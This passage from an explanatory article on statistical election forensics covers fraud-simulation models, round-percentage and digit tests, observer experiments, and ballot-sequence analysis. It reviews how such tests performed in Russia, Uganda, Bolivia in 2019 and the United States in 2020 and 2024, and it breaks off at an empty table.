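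The case for large-scale fraud in 2011 is therefore strong, but the figure of 11 million is much less certain because it assumes that k stays constant as turnout rises, which the data cannot confirm.

### A model with two kinds of fraud

Klimek and colleagues simulated elections with various amounts of fraud and looked for the simulation that best matched the official results. Their model distinguishes incremental fraud, which gives the winner some extra votes, from extreme fraud, which gives the winner nearly all the votes. The parameter fᵢ is the share of polling stations with incremental fraud, and fₑ is the share with extreme fraud.

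The simulation first gives each station an honest turnout, a, and an honest share for the winner, v, drawn at random from normal distributions. If the station then suffers incremental fraud, the winner's votes become:

W = N × [a × v + x × (1 − a) + x^α × (1 − v) × a]

N is the number of registered voters. The first term inside the brackets is the winner's honest vote. The second is the fraction x of non-voters who are falsely counted as voting for the winner, and the third is the fraction x^α of the opposition's votes that are switched to the winner. Because x lies between 0 and 1, a large α means officials mainly stuff ballots, while an α below 1 means they mainly steal votes.

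The invented station has 198 people without a valid vote, including the 15 whose ballots officials rejected. If x is 0.2, A gains about 40 votes from them. With an α of 2.3, the best fit for Russia in 2011, A would also take about 4 of B's 174 votes. The best fit for Uganda was 0.31, which would raise that number to about 106. Extreme fraud uses the same formula, but x is close to 1, averaging about 0.94. At that average and with the Russian α, the station would report 98% turnout and 96% of the vote for A.

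Klimek and colleagues estimated fᵢ and fₑ by trying every combination in steps of 0.01, together with many values of α. They kept the combination that produced the distribution of the winner's votes closest to the real one, and averaged the results of 100 runs.

| Election | Incremental fraud (fᵢ) | Extreme fraud (fₑ) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| Russia 2007 | 0.64 | 0.038 |
| Russia 2011 | 0.64 | 0.033 |
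| Russia 2012 | 0.39 | 0.021 |
| Uganda | 0.49 | 0.011 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 0 |

Results for the other countries, including Canada and Finland, were also at or near zero. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* reports an fᵢ of 0.058, with an uncertainty of 0.019, from the same kind of test.

A value of 0.64 means that the best-fitting simulation contained some fraud at 64% of stations, perhaps only a few votes at many of them, not that 64% of the votes were false. The value also depends heavily on how the model defines an honest election. Klimek and colleagues centred honest support on the peak of the observed distribution, measured its spread only from the stations below the peak, and assumed an equal spread above it. If a party has genuine strongholds but no equally weak areas, the model can count the strongholds as incremental fraud.

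Klimek and colleagues accept that differences within a country can affect fᵢ, but insist that these differences cannot explain extreme fraud. They are probably right about Russia. In 2011, United Russia won every vote in roughly 3,000 units with turnout near 100%. These units had more than two million eligible voters, too many for hospitals and ships to account for. The researchers had also excluded units with fewer than 100 voters, and their findings barely changed when they raised the limit to 500.

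### Too many round percentages

In Podlazov and Makarov's view, turnout plots give only a qualitative idea of the scale of fraud, whereas analysts can calculate how likely an excess of round percentages is to arise by chance. Analysts look for this excess because officials who falsify results may aim for an attractive figure, such as a turnout of 75%, and adjust the counts until they reach it.

Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, looked for such targets in seven Russian elections from 2000 to 2012. They counted the stations where turnout or the leader's share came within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Russian result sheets contain only counts, so a tired official who rounds them off would not usually produce a round percentage. At a station with 974 registered voters, for example, a 70% turnout requires 682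 ballots. When Kobak and colleagues removed all stations with relevant counts ending in zero, the excess of near-whole percentages shrank only slightly.

Some stations will report round percentages by chance. If each percentage has a one in ten chance of falling that close to a whole number, about 19% of stations should have at least one round percentage. But the proportion also depends on the size of the stations. Where 100 people are registered, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times. At every station they treated the reported turnout as the chance that each registered voter takes part, and drew a new turnout at random. They did the same for the leader's share. The simulated stations were as large as the real ones, so the simulations also produced the round percentages that come from dividing small whole numbers.

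The elections of 2000 and 2003 had about as many round percentages as the simulations. Every election from 2004 onwards had more than any of the 10,000 simulations. The surplus was around 1,000 of some 95,000 stations in most years and almost 2,000 in 2008. It occurred at percentages above about 70 and was largest at multiples of five. Results just above a whole number were more common than results just below it, as one would expect if officials wanted to reach a target. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland had no surplus.

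Fifteen regions produced nearly all of the anomaly. Without them, the cluster near 100% turnout disappeared from the Russian plots, and the link between turnout and the leader's share became much weaker. Two tests with different assumptions thus identified the same regions. In their 2012 paper, Kobak and colleagues had reported that in eight constituencies in 2011, United Russia's count at half the stations was exactly the number of ballots multiplied by one fixed percentage and rounded to the nearest vote. This pattern is even harder to explain innocently.

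Without a simulation, it is easy to mistake round percentages for signs of fraud, because they can be common even in honest counts. *Detecting Election Fraud from Irregularities in Vote-Share Distributions* (Rozenas 2017) illustrates this with an electorate of nine people. A party can get exactly half the vote in four ways (one vote out of two, two out of four, three out of six or four out of eight), but four-sevenths in only one. The same thing happens at realistic sizes. In a precinct with 1,000 voters, an expected turnout of 50% and expected support of 59%, the party has a 0.7% chance of getting exactly 60% and only a 0.09% chance of getting exactly 59%. This is because 60% is possible whenever the number of votes cast is a multiple of 5, while 59% requires a multiple of 100.

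In his correction, Rozenas first estimates smooth distributions of turnout and support across the whole country. He assumes that voters' underlying support does not bunch at particular values, since there is no reason for support for a party to be exactly 65% in many precincts. He then simulates 1,000 elections from those distributions and records how high the spikes get at each percentage. A spike in the real results counts as suspicious only if it exceeds the highest one in all the simulations. He estimates fraud as the proportion of precincts by which suspicious spikes exceed the simulated average.

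In Russia in 2011, spikes at 75%, 85% and several points above 90% were too large for chance, although the tallest spike, at 50%, was not evidence of fraud. Together, the spikes that were too large for chance imply that about 1% of precincts had falsified results, compared with 0.24% in Russia in 2003 and 0.07% in Canada in 2011. One percent of Russia's stations is roughly 950, close to the surplus that Kobak and colleagues found with a different simulation.

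This count includes only stations where officials hit a round target, so it misses results falsified without one. Rozenas calls it most likely a lower bound. Kobak and colleagues likewise say their method cannot measure the overall effect of the fraud.

Once a simulation has accounted for the peaks caused by fractions, few innocent explanations remain. Neretin, though sceptical, could explain the regular peaks in United Russia's share only by invented results or upward rounding. For turnout, he also suggested that officials with a target may have kept bringing in real voters until they reached it.

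Rozenas also ran digit tests on simulated elections in which he had replaced some results with round percentages. The last-digit test failed to detect the fraud, and the second-digit test signalled fraud even in an election he had not altered. Detecting manipulated percentages evidently requires different tests from detecting manipulated counts.

### eforensics

The Klimek model gives one estimate of fraud for a whole election. Mebane and several colleagues rebuilt it as a statistical model called eforensics, which also estimates where the fraud took place and how many votes it involved. Eforensics is a finite mixture model, which assumes that each station belongs to one of several groups but that nobody can observe which one. *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* (Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane, 2018) defines three of these groups, or latent classes: no fraud, incremental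 fraud and extreme fraud.

The necessary data are the numbers of eligible voters, valid votes and votes for the leading party at each station. Analysts can add covariates, which are characteristics of the voters or the place that might affect turnout and support. If t is the true turnout and v the leader's true share, the reported figures for a station with fraud are:

abstentions = (1 − t) × (1 − m)

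votes for the leader = t × v + m × (1 − t) + s × t × (1 − v)

Both are shares of eligible voters. A fraction m of non-voters becomes manufactured votes, and a fraction s of opposition votes becomes stolen votes. Both m and s are zero in the no-fraud class, moderate in the incremental class, and large in the extreme class.

The estimation is Bayesian. It combines prior assumptions about the unknown quantities with the reported results to produce a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible value. For example, suppose 20% of stations belong to the incremental class and 80% to the no-fraud class. If one station's figures are four times as likely under incremental fraud as under honest voting, the posterior probability of fraud at that station is 50%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. In practice, the model has to estimate both the 20% and the factor of four from the same election.

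The posterior is therefore a probability on the condition that the model is right. Mebane uses the term "eforensics-fraudulent" for votes that were counted for the leader but, according to the model, should have been abstentions or votes for somebody else. His slides from 2024 give these estimates:

| | Uganda 2006 | Uganda 2011 | Ohio 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations or precincts | 19,750 | 23,827 | 11,364 |
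| With incremental fraud | 4,092 | 3,921 | 1,924 |
| With extreme fraud | 533 | 447 | 5 |
| eforensics-fraudulent votes | 362,063 | 312,556 | 177,874 |
| As a share of the leader's votes | 8.8% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

For Uganda, the incremental class contains about a fifth of the stations in each year, whereas Klimek and colleagues estimated about half. The two estimates differ widely even though both models are built on the same idea of fraud.

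The Ohio results are more troubling. Estimated fraud in the American presidential election there makes up a slightly larger share of the leader's votes than in Uganda's 2011 election. The only clear difference is that the Ohio estimate includes almost no extreme fraud. Unless incremental fraud really was as common in Ohio as in Uganda, much of what the model classifies as incremental fraud must be something else. The 99.5% interval for Ohio is narrow, from about 166,000 to 187,000 votes, but it covers only uncertainty within the model and doesn't account for the possibility that the model misclassified honest votes as fraudulent.

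Mebane and his colleagues acknowledge this problem themselves. The model identifies fraud from clusters of stations with unusual turnout and support. Ferrari and colleagues note that strategic behaviour can create such clusters too, because fraud and strategic behaviour both lead groups of people to act alike. Strategic voting, which also distorts second-digit tests, could raise A's share wherever B threatens to win. If the close race also raised turnout, those stations would resemble stations with stuffed ballots. Hicken and Mebane report that fraud estimates from both eforensics' predecessor and the original Klimek simulation are related to measures of strategic behaviour.

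Adding covariates to a model does not necessarily separate fraud from ordinary politics. If the estimated fraud shrinks when an analyst includes the ethnic make-up of each area, for example, the original estimate may have partly reflected ordinary politics. Or the covariate may identify the places where officials found it easiest to cheat. Hicken and Mebane do not choose between these readings, and even wonder whether claims of strategic voting might sometimes be a cover story for fraud.

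Regional averages cause the same trouble. Mebane's plot of Uganda in 2011 has an obvious tail, and he asks whether the anomaly is "brittle" once he removes the differences between provinces. The estimates in the table already allow each Ugandan province or district, and each Ohio county, its own level of turnout and support. This helps avoid flagging strongholds with honest counts, but it also hides fraud that officials spread evenly over a whole province, because the inflated level becomes part of that province's baseline.

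In the model, only one party can gain from fraud, which limits its use in disputed elections where more than one side may have cheated. An analyst who names party A as the leader will never find votes that party B's supporters stuffed. Mebane says the most important question is whether eforensics-fraudulent votes measure malevolent distortions of what voters wanted, and he has looked for an answer in the decisions of election courts.

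## Checks against elections whose honesty is known

Independent evidence of fraud is scarce. So to learn how often the tests err, researchers have simulated elections, sent observers to randomly chosen polling stations and, in one Russian town, compared photographs of the bags in which officials stored the ballots.

### Second digits in simulated and real elections

*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* compared the second-digit test to a coin toss, based partly on 136 simulated elections with 1,000 districts each. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook gave each voter a position on two political issues, and everyone who turned out voted for whichever of two candidates had positions closer to their own. The test checked whether the mean second digit of each candidate's counts differed from 4.187, at a threshold that should produce false positives only 1% of the time. The researchers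 then moved between 0 and 30% of the loser's votes to the winner in every district and ran the test again.

The test had a nominal false positive rate of 1%. When all districts had the same number of voters, it signalled fraud in 78% of the honest cases and 71% of the fraudulent ones. When district sizes varied, as they do in real elections, it signalled fraud in 34% of the honest cases and 40% of the fraudulent ones.

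In his reply, Mebane objected that real precincts never have 10,000 or 20,000 voters, as many of the simulated districts did. That is a fair criticism, but the test also performed poorly in simulations where districts varied in size and averaged 1,000 voters, signalling fraud in 37% of honest cases and 44% of fraudulent ones. He also objected that nobody had shown that the digits in these simulations resemble those of any actual election. This objection is harder to answer, and it means that the 34% cannot be used to estimate how often the test errs in practice.

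Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff was close to a controlled experiment because it was held twice with the same candidates and voters. In November the election commission declared that Viktor Yanukovich had beaten Viktor Yushchenko by 49.5% to 46.6%. An official in the president's administration then testified that the commission's totals included 1.1 million votes for Yanukovich that had not appeared on a parallel computer system receiving the same returns. The Supreme Court ordered a second runoff, which Yushchenko won in December by 52.0% to 44.2% with many more observers present. A good test should therefore signal fraud in November and not in December.

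| Mean second digit (4.187 expected) | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Yanukovich's votes | 4.37 | 4.28 |
| Yushchenko's votes | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Turnout | 4.22 | 4.39 |

Ballot stuffing had inflated the turnout figures in the fraudulent election, yet they fit Benford's law better than those from the clean one. But these means come from only 755 county totals, and in 95% of honest elections such a mean would fall between about 3.98 and 4.39 by chance. None of the six values is clear evidence of fraud, so the test missed more than a million false votes, though it was applied to the county totals Mebane had objected to.

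Other methods did distinguish the two votes. According to Deckert and colleagues, turnout distributions, the relation between turnout and vote share, and last digits were all consistent with between 1.5 and 3 million suspect votes in November and almost none in December. Two of the three researchers had helped develop some of these methods, and the fraud was obvious, since some districts reported turnout above 100%.

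Their second Ukrainian case uses precinct counts from the 2007 parliamentary election. Officials in the Donetsk region apparently moved at least 100,000 votes from Yanukovich's Party of Regions to the allied Socialists, who needed 3% nationally to enter parliament. Regions lost 5–10% of its Donetsk votes this way, and the transferred votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total there. The mean second digit was 4.08 for the Socialists, well within the range expected by chance, and 3.66 for Regions, far outside it. The test therefore flagged the Regions count, which was mostly genuine, and missed the fraud in the Socialist count, which was mostly false. This is the most damaging result for the second-digit test, although the evidence for the transfer comes largely from the returns, in which the Socialists beat Regions by a factor of five or ten in many of the suspect precincts.

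The evidence from Russia's 2008 presidential election is weaker. Deckert and colleagues ranked the regions by how far their mean second digit was from 4.187. St Petersburg came second, while Bashkortostan, an ethnic republic they considered a prime suspect, came 71st. Mebane pointed out that he and Kirill Kalinin had found a suspicious pattern of round turnout figures that was perhaps even stronger in ordinary provinces than in the republics. If so, the ranking may seem wrong partly because Deckert and colleagues suspected the wrong regions.

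### Observers at random stations in Moscow

The strongest evidence for turnout and vote-share tests comes from Moscow. Neretin had attributed the two groups of polling stations in the December 2011 results to different kinds of neighbourhood. Ruben Enikolopov and four colleagues ran an experiment during that election that tests his explanation.

FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012) describes the design of the Moscow field experiment. A voluntary organisation, Citizen Observer, trained more than 500 people. The stations in each electoral district were listed by official number and every 25th was selected, which gave 185 stations. The organisation had enough observers for 156 of them, out of 3,164 ordinary stations in the city. Stations selected in a similar way had not differed from the others in the 2007 election. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant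 electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) reports that the organisers kept the list secret from officials and observers until the last possible moment.

At the observed stations, United Russia's share was 10.8 percentage points lower than elsewhere and turnout was 6.5 points lower. On this evidence, the party's true share in Moscow was at most about 36%, compared with an official 46.5%. The difference is about 635,000 votes, or 200 per station.

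The experiment also explains the two groups. At stations without observers, United Russia's vote shares had peaks near 25% and 55%. The upper peak was much smaller at observed stations, and it disappeared at the 75 stations where observers reported no serious violations. If the peaks had reflected differences between neighbourhoods, placing observers at random would not have shrunk the upper one.

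Observers cannot prevent all fraud, so 635,000 is a minimum. Enikolopov and his colleagues also compared the unobserved stations with only those 75, which raised the estimate to 1.09 million votes. This figure is less reliable because the 75 stations are not a random sample. Some may have been in areas where United Russia was already weak, or where officials had never planned to cheat.

Observers may also change how people vote. Bochsler and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment in Armenia, where the opposition did worse at stations that international observers had not visited. In Moscow, though, it seems unlikely that a few volunteers in a polling station kept 6.5% of the electorate at home.

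A second experiment in the same Russian election found, by contrast, that observers had small effects on turnout and on the vote for the ruling party, United Russia. The organisers had assigned 768 observers at random to polling stations in 21 cities (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson 2016, *Election observer effects*). Democracy International's *Golos Impact Evaluation* (2013) likewise found little evidence that observers from Golos, a leading Russian monitoring group, prevented ballot stuffing. United Russia did worse at the stations Golos observed than at others in the same neighbourhood, but Golos had not chosen its stations at random. It also had only about 2,000 monitors for some 4,000 stations, so many monitors cannot have stayed at one station all day.

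A small observer effect may mean that there was little fraud, or that officials cheated in front of the observers or after they left. The Moscow experiment is therefore good evidence that the high-turnout group in that city was largely fraudulent, but it cannot confirm the estimate of 11 million anomalous votes nationwide.

Moscow also provides a correct negative. In March 2012, turnout there was no longer linked to the leader's share of the vote, and counts by Citizen Observer, Golos and other groups nearly matched the official result, according to FREE Policy Briefs.

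### Nine polling stations in Vlasikha

Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow, elected its council over three days in September 2024. On the first two evenings, officials sealed that day's ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe. Podlazov and Makarov compared photographs and videos of the bags before and after storage. At seven of the nine polling stations, the sealing tape or the whole bag had changed, although the serial number was the same. Somebody had apparently obtained duplicate bags and replaced the ballots overnight.

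A turnout test would have missed this fraud. Podlazov and Makarov instead used transcripts of the counts, in which officials read out every ballot. Voters' ballots should arrive in a fairly random order, whereas a stack of replacements produces long runs of the same choices. At station 214, one Communist candidate had votes on 64 of 388 ballots, about one in six, yet officials read out 163 in a row without a vote for that candidate. At station 220, the same five candidates were chosen on 129 ballots, exactly the number that had been in the bag from the first day.

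One of the two tests calculates how likely the longest run is to arise by chance. The other does the same for the number of switches between ballots with and without a vote for a candidate. The table gives the smaller of the two probabilities, corrected for the number of candidates.

| Station | Signs of tampering in the images | Deliberate mixing of ballots before the count | Probability in an honest count |
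|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Yes | Yes | 1 in 20,000 |
| 213 | Yes | No record | 1 in 30,000 |
| 214 | Yes | No | Below 1 in a billion |
| 215 | No | No | 1 in 160 |
| 216 | Yes | Yes | Below 1 in a billion |
| 217 | Yes | Yes | 1 in 400 |
| 218 | Yes | No | Below 1 in a billion |
| 219 | Yes | No | Below 1 in a billion |
| 220 | Inconclusive | No | Below 1 in a billion |

The agreement is impressive, but it depends on the threshold. At the usual 5%, or even at 1%, the tests would have flagged station 215, the only one that appears to have been honest. Podlazov and Makarov suspect that its ballots were not completely independent. At their preferred threshold of one in a billion, the tests missed stations 212, 213 and 217. Podlazov and Makarov detected the fraud at station 217 with a revised test that treats a vote for all five leading candidates as a single choice. The revised test did not flag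 station 215, but they devised it after seeing the data.

Nine stations are also too few to measure error rates. Even a perfect result, seven detections out of seven, would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, and one honest station provides almost no information about false positives. The fraud has also not been officially confirmed. Makarov, a member of the town's election commission, reported it to the police, who seized used bags from one station and later destroyed them "as garbage".

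Podlazov and Makarov (2025), in *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies*, added a measure that mixing the ballots cannot affect. With 11 candidates and up to five marks, there are 1,023 ways to fill in a ballot. If fᵢ is the share of ballots filled in the i-th way, the entropy is:

I = −(the sum, over all ways i, of fᵢ × log₂ fᵢ)

Entropy is 0 if all ballots are identical and 1 if half the voters choose one list of candidates and half another. It was highest at station 215 and below 1 at station 218, where nearly all the ballots from the first two days appear to have been replaced. But station 212 had the second-highest entropy despite the tampering there. Its false ballots seem to have opposed the Communists in many different combinations instead of supporting one fixed list. The researchers acknowledge that honest stations have no fixed expected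 entropy, so they can only compare stations with one another.

These tests need a recording of the whole count. If officials publish only the totals, nobody can apply them.

### Detectors trained on simulated fraud

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to classify new cases from examples that people have labelled, but few elections are labelled as honest or fraudulent. Even *RED*, a recent dataset of Russian results from 2000 to 2024, contains indicators of fraud but does not identify it precisely. Some researchers have therefore created their own examples by simulating honest elections and then falsifying some of them.

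Cantú and Saiegh (2011), in *Fraudulent Democracy?*, studied the Argentine province of Buenos Aires, where historians believe the Conservatives stole several elections in the 1930s and early 1940s. They simulated 10,000 elections with 100 districts each. In about half of the elections, party A lost 30% of its votes in every district, and party B gained 1.2 votes for each one A lost. Their program classified 94% of the simulated elections correctly using only the mean of the first digits of B's counts and how often those digits were 1. First digits are less problematic for these district counts than for polling-station counts, because the districts varied greatly in size.

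The results of Cantú and Saiegh's method also matched the historians' judgments of four real elections. The estimated probability of fraud was 95% for 1935 and 92% for 1941, and the estimated probability of an honest election was 82% for 1931 and 76% for 1940. Only two of these successes are independent, because Cantú and Saiegh used the 1931 and 1935 results to choose the settings of their simulation. Random guessing would get both 1940 and 1941 right a quarter of the time.

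The 1936 election was a harder test because the election board had annulled results from individual polling stations. The program gave the 66 districts with annulled stations a 61% probability of fraud, and the other 34 a 60% probability of being clean. Both results are consistent with the annulments, but the probabilities are not far above 50%.

The program's classifications also depend on the size of the fraud in its training examples. It classified all four of the other elections as clean when Cantú and Saiegh simulated much less fraud, and all four as fraudulent when they simulated much more.

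Zhang, Alvarez and Levin (2019), in *Election forensics: Using machine learning and synthetic data for possible election anomaly detection*, encountered the same difficulty with far more data, from about 90,000 polling stations in Argentina's 2015 presidential election. They used a statistical model to predict honest results for each station from local demographics and the previous election. They then added stuffed or stolen votes for the governing party to some of these results, and trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to recognise the altered results. It correctly identified 97% of the clean simulated stations.

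Applied to the real results, the program classified 13.7% of stations as at risk, mostly of ballot stuffing. Nobody knows how many of these stations had any fraud. The total also varied with the assumptions behind the training examples:

| Assumption about falsified stations in the training data | Real stations classified as at risk |
|---|---|
| Governing party takes 10% of its rivals' votes | 38% |
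| Governing party takes 90% of its rivals' votes | 3% |
| Stuffing turns 10% of abstentions into votes | 32% |
| Stuffing turns 90% of abstentions into votes | 5% |

The program flags more stations when the simulated fraud is small, because slightly falsified results look much like ordinary ones. An analyst would have to know roughly how much fraud took place at each station before the program could locate it. High accuracy on simulated data shows only that the program has learned to recognise the fraud its designers added to the data.

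### Why the error rates are unknown

The Venice Commission report by Bochsler and colleagues concludes that the rates of false positives and missed frauds are unknown for all these methods. Analysts would need a reliable model of results without fraud to calculate the false positive rate, and they would also need a model of the fraud to calculate how often it is missed.

Unlike statistical election forensics, a risk-limiting audit needs no model of how people vote or how someone might have cheated, because its probabilities come from the auditors' random draw of ballots.

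Leemann and Bochsler studied a referendum in which a few municipalities had broken the rules by destroying ballots before a recount. They tested wards with known irregularities separately from wards without them. If the wards without known irregularities pass, local voting habits are less likely to explain why other wards fail. This comparison is better than borrowing a null model from another country, but it works only if the wards presumed clean really are clean and otherwise resemble the suspect ones.

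### What an alarm is worth

The probability that a flagged election was fraudulent depends on both the test's error rates and the base rate, the share of such elections that are fraudulent. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, and an analyst applies it to 1,000 elections, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 80 of the fraudulent elections and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so 64% of the 125 flagged elections are fraudulent. If only 10 of the 1,000 elections are fraudulent, the test flags 8 of them and about 50 honest ones, so only 14% of the flagged elections are fraudulent.

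The last column below uses the rates from Deckert and colleagues' simulations with varied districts, in which the second-digit test had 40% power and a 34% false positive rate.

| Share of elections with fraud | True alarms, 80% power and 5% false positives | True alarms, simulated second-digit test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 87% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 1.2% |

An alarm from the second-digit test would hardly change an analyst's opinion in any of these cases. The first row is close to the share of elections since the 2000s that, according to Bochsler and colleagues, have been criticized for large-scale fraud or manipulation. The last row may be more realistic for a country with secure ballots and a long record of honest counts. The same alarm is therefore less likely to indicate fraud there than in a country where officials often falsify results.

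The problem is worse when analysts test individual polling stations. In a country with 100,000 honest stations, a test with a 1% false positive rate flags 1,000 of them. If 1,000 of the 100,000 stations are fraudulent and the test detects 80% of those, it flags 800 fraudulent stations and 990 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged stations are honest.

The total number of alarms would still be informative. If errors at different stations are independent, the number of false alarms would rarely differ from 1,000 by more than about 60, so 1,790 alarms would be strong evidence that something was wrong somewhere. But this inference depends on the false positive rate being 1%, as the analyst believes. If it were 1.8%, 100,000 honest stations would produce about as many alarms.

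## Disputed elections in which the statistics raised the alarm

During a disputed election, analysts have days rather than years to check their work, and politicians may act on the first result they hear. The most serious example is Bolivia, where a mistaken statistical finding helped bring down a president.

### Bolivia, 2019

Evo Morales, who had governed since 2006, was seeking a fourth term and needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a runoff. At 7:50 p.m. on election night, with about 83% of polling stations counted, the electoral authority put him 7.87 points ahead of Carlos Mesa. It then unexpectedly stopped publishing updates for almost 24 hours. When it resumed, Morales led by 10.15 points, and his final margin was 10.57.

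The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in trend. Its auditors later attributed Morales's first-round victory to "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count". The implied null model was that his share would change smoothly in an honest count, so a sudden jump suggested that somebody had added votes to the late result sheets.

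In *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022) explain why late votes would have favoured Morales even without fraud. Bolivia picks the officials for each polling station at random from that station's own voters. Where voters have less schooling, the officials usually do too, and they take slightly longer to count. Less educated Bolivians were also more likely to support Morales. Small delays mattered because nearly all stations reported within four and a half hours. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a station from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. Morales's average margin rose from near zero to about 40 points over the evening, but the rise was much smaller once the researchers allowed for education, region and how rural an area was.

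The counting procedure could also produce sudden jumps. Staff at a central office retyped the figures from photographs of the sheets, picking photographs at random from those that had already arrived. Suppose 100 sheets arrive, and Morales's share starts at 10% and rises by half a point with each sheet. If staff retype the first 50 as they arrive, the fiftieth shows 34.5%. If they then stop for the night while the other 50 come in, the next morning's sheets appear in random order and average about 47%. The plot jumps by almost 13 points, although nobody has altered a vote. Bolivian staff did stop for the night, at 8:07 p.m., and Morales's share jumped when they resumed.

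The OAS reported its jump three minutes earlier, at the 95% mark, where Idrobo and colleagues found none. The OAS analysis used local constant regression, which estimates the trend at each point by averaging the sheets around it. At the mark, each average includes sheets from only one side. If Morales's share rises by one point with every 1% of the count, and each average covers 4% of the count, the estimate just before the mark is two points too low and the one just after it is two points too high. A smooth trend then appears to jump by four points. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared.

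The OAS also published a graph from the slower official count, which showed a "striking upward trend" at the end. The trend appeared because the analysis sorted the time stamps alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. right after 7:01 a.m. David Rosnick found the mistake after the OAS released its data and code, and the late surge disappeared when the time stamps were put in chronological order.

Idrobo and colleagues estimate the jump at 95% as 2.7 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 7.3. A jump of 7.3 points, if it affected every later sheet and came entirely from Mesa's votes, would have added about 0.7 points to the margin, more than the 0.57 points by which Morales cleared the threshold. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence for a surge but cannot rule out one large enough to change the outcome, and Idrobo and colleagues do not claim that the election was clean. Mebane (2019) applied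 eforensics to the same election and estimated about 22,500 "fraudulent" votes for Morales, too few to change the outcome.

Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared stations within the same polling centre, which has six on average, and found that Morales did better at those that reported after the interruption. But Bolivia assigns voters to stations alphabetically, and surnames are related to ethnicity, which is related to education and to support for Morales. Rosnick (2022) concluded that Escobari and Hoover's methods detect fraud where none exists. *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo and colleagues, 2024) responds to a journal article that again claimed statistical evidence of fraud.

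Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic* defended the OAS's finding against an earlier critique by MIT-affiliated researchers, arguing that the late shift "strains credulity". The OAS also had evidence that did not depend on the trend. Its auditors alleged that officials had falsified result sheets, some seemingly in the same handwriting, and used undeclared computer servers. The statistical errors do not refute those allegations, which investigators can check against documents and computer records.

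The OAS released its preliminary audit on 10 November, and that afternoon Morales agreed to hold new elections. Hours later the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. Opponents demanding his resignation had cited the "inexplicable" change in the trend. They also objected to his running again after he lost a referendum on abolishing term limits. Within a week of the change of government, security forces killed twenty of his supporters. In October 2020 his former economy minister, Luis Arce, won the new election in the first round with 55.1% of the vote.

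### The United States, 2020

After the 2020 presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump argued that Joe Biden's precinct counts in Chicago, Philadelphia and other cities violated Benford's law, while Trump's followed it. Chance's *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections* rejects the argument because Biden's counts, like most polling station counts, varied too little in size for the law to apply.

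Trump's precinct counts may fit Benford's law better than Biden's simply because Trump is unpopular there. Suppose 500 people vote in each precinct, Biden gets between 60% and 96% of the vote, and Trump gets the rest. Biden's counts all lie between 300 and 480, so they begin with 3 or 4. Trump's lie between 20 and 200 and can begin with any digit.

A similar claim about Pennsylvania's 67 counties deserved more attention, because county totals do span several powers of ten. Biden's first digits produced a chi-square of 16.7, slightly above the 5% threshold of 15.5, and Trump's produced 5.7. In the Chance article, Brooks Groharing and David McCune calculated the same statistic for both parties in seven elections, in every state with at least 40 counties. Of the 448 results, 64 (14%) exceeded the threshold, compared with the expected 5%, and 52 were higher than Biden's. The chi-square for Republican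 counts in Iowa exceeded 27 in all seven elections. Also, if officials had thrown away Trump's ballots, as he claimed, his counts should have looked irregular, but their chi-square was well below the threshold.

*No evidence for systematic voter fraud* (Eggers, Garro and Grimmer, 2021) reviewed the most widespread statistical claims about the 2020 US presidential election and concluded that each supposed anomaly was "either not a fact or not anomalous". One claim concerned the 19 "bellwether" counties that had voted for the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016, of which Biden won only one. But county results had changed little since 2016, when many of the bellwethers had voted heavily for Trump. Under a model that predicted each county's vote only from its 2016 result, Biden's expected number of wins among the 19 was 1.65.

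In a lawsuit, Texas put Biden's chance of winning legitimately at one in a quadrillion. Its expert, Charles Cicchetti, had tested whether Biden and Hillary Clinton had the same expected number of votes in particular states. In Arizona, Biden won 49.4% of 3.33 million votes and Clinton had won 44.6% of 2.41 million in 2016, so the test overwhelmingly rejected that hypothesis. This showed only that the two elections were different, which nobody doubted. When Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to state results going back to 1960, it rejected the hypothesis in 1,488 of 1,498 cases.

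Paper records later provided more direct evidence. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, with no systematic bias towards either candidate.

### The United States, 2024

Four years later, Trump won and some of his opponents took up similar methods. The Election Truth Alliance, a Nevada nonprofit whose three leaders had met on Reddit, plotted turnout and vote share in Pennsylvania. According to Reason (2025), its co-founder Nathan Taylor compared the plots with those from Russia and Uganda and alleged that an algorithm might have shifted up to 190,000 votes in a state Trump had won by 120,266.

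The Election Truth Alliance's *Analysis of 2024 Election Results in Clark County Indicates Manipulation* reported a suspicious rise in Trump's early vote on some counting machines in Nevada, but no significant signs of manipulation in postal or election-day votes. Neugeboren (2025), in *Did Republicans switch votes to Trump in Nevada in the 2024 election?*, reported that the votes on machines with high Trump shares came from strongly Republican precincts.

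The Alliance became more credible when Mebane agreed to analyse Pennsylvania himself. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Expert on voter fraud finds evidence of serious fraud in Pennsylvania* (2025) reproduces the Alliance's summary of his working paper.

| Estimate for Pennsylvania | Votes |
|---|---|
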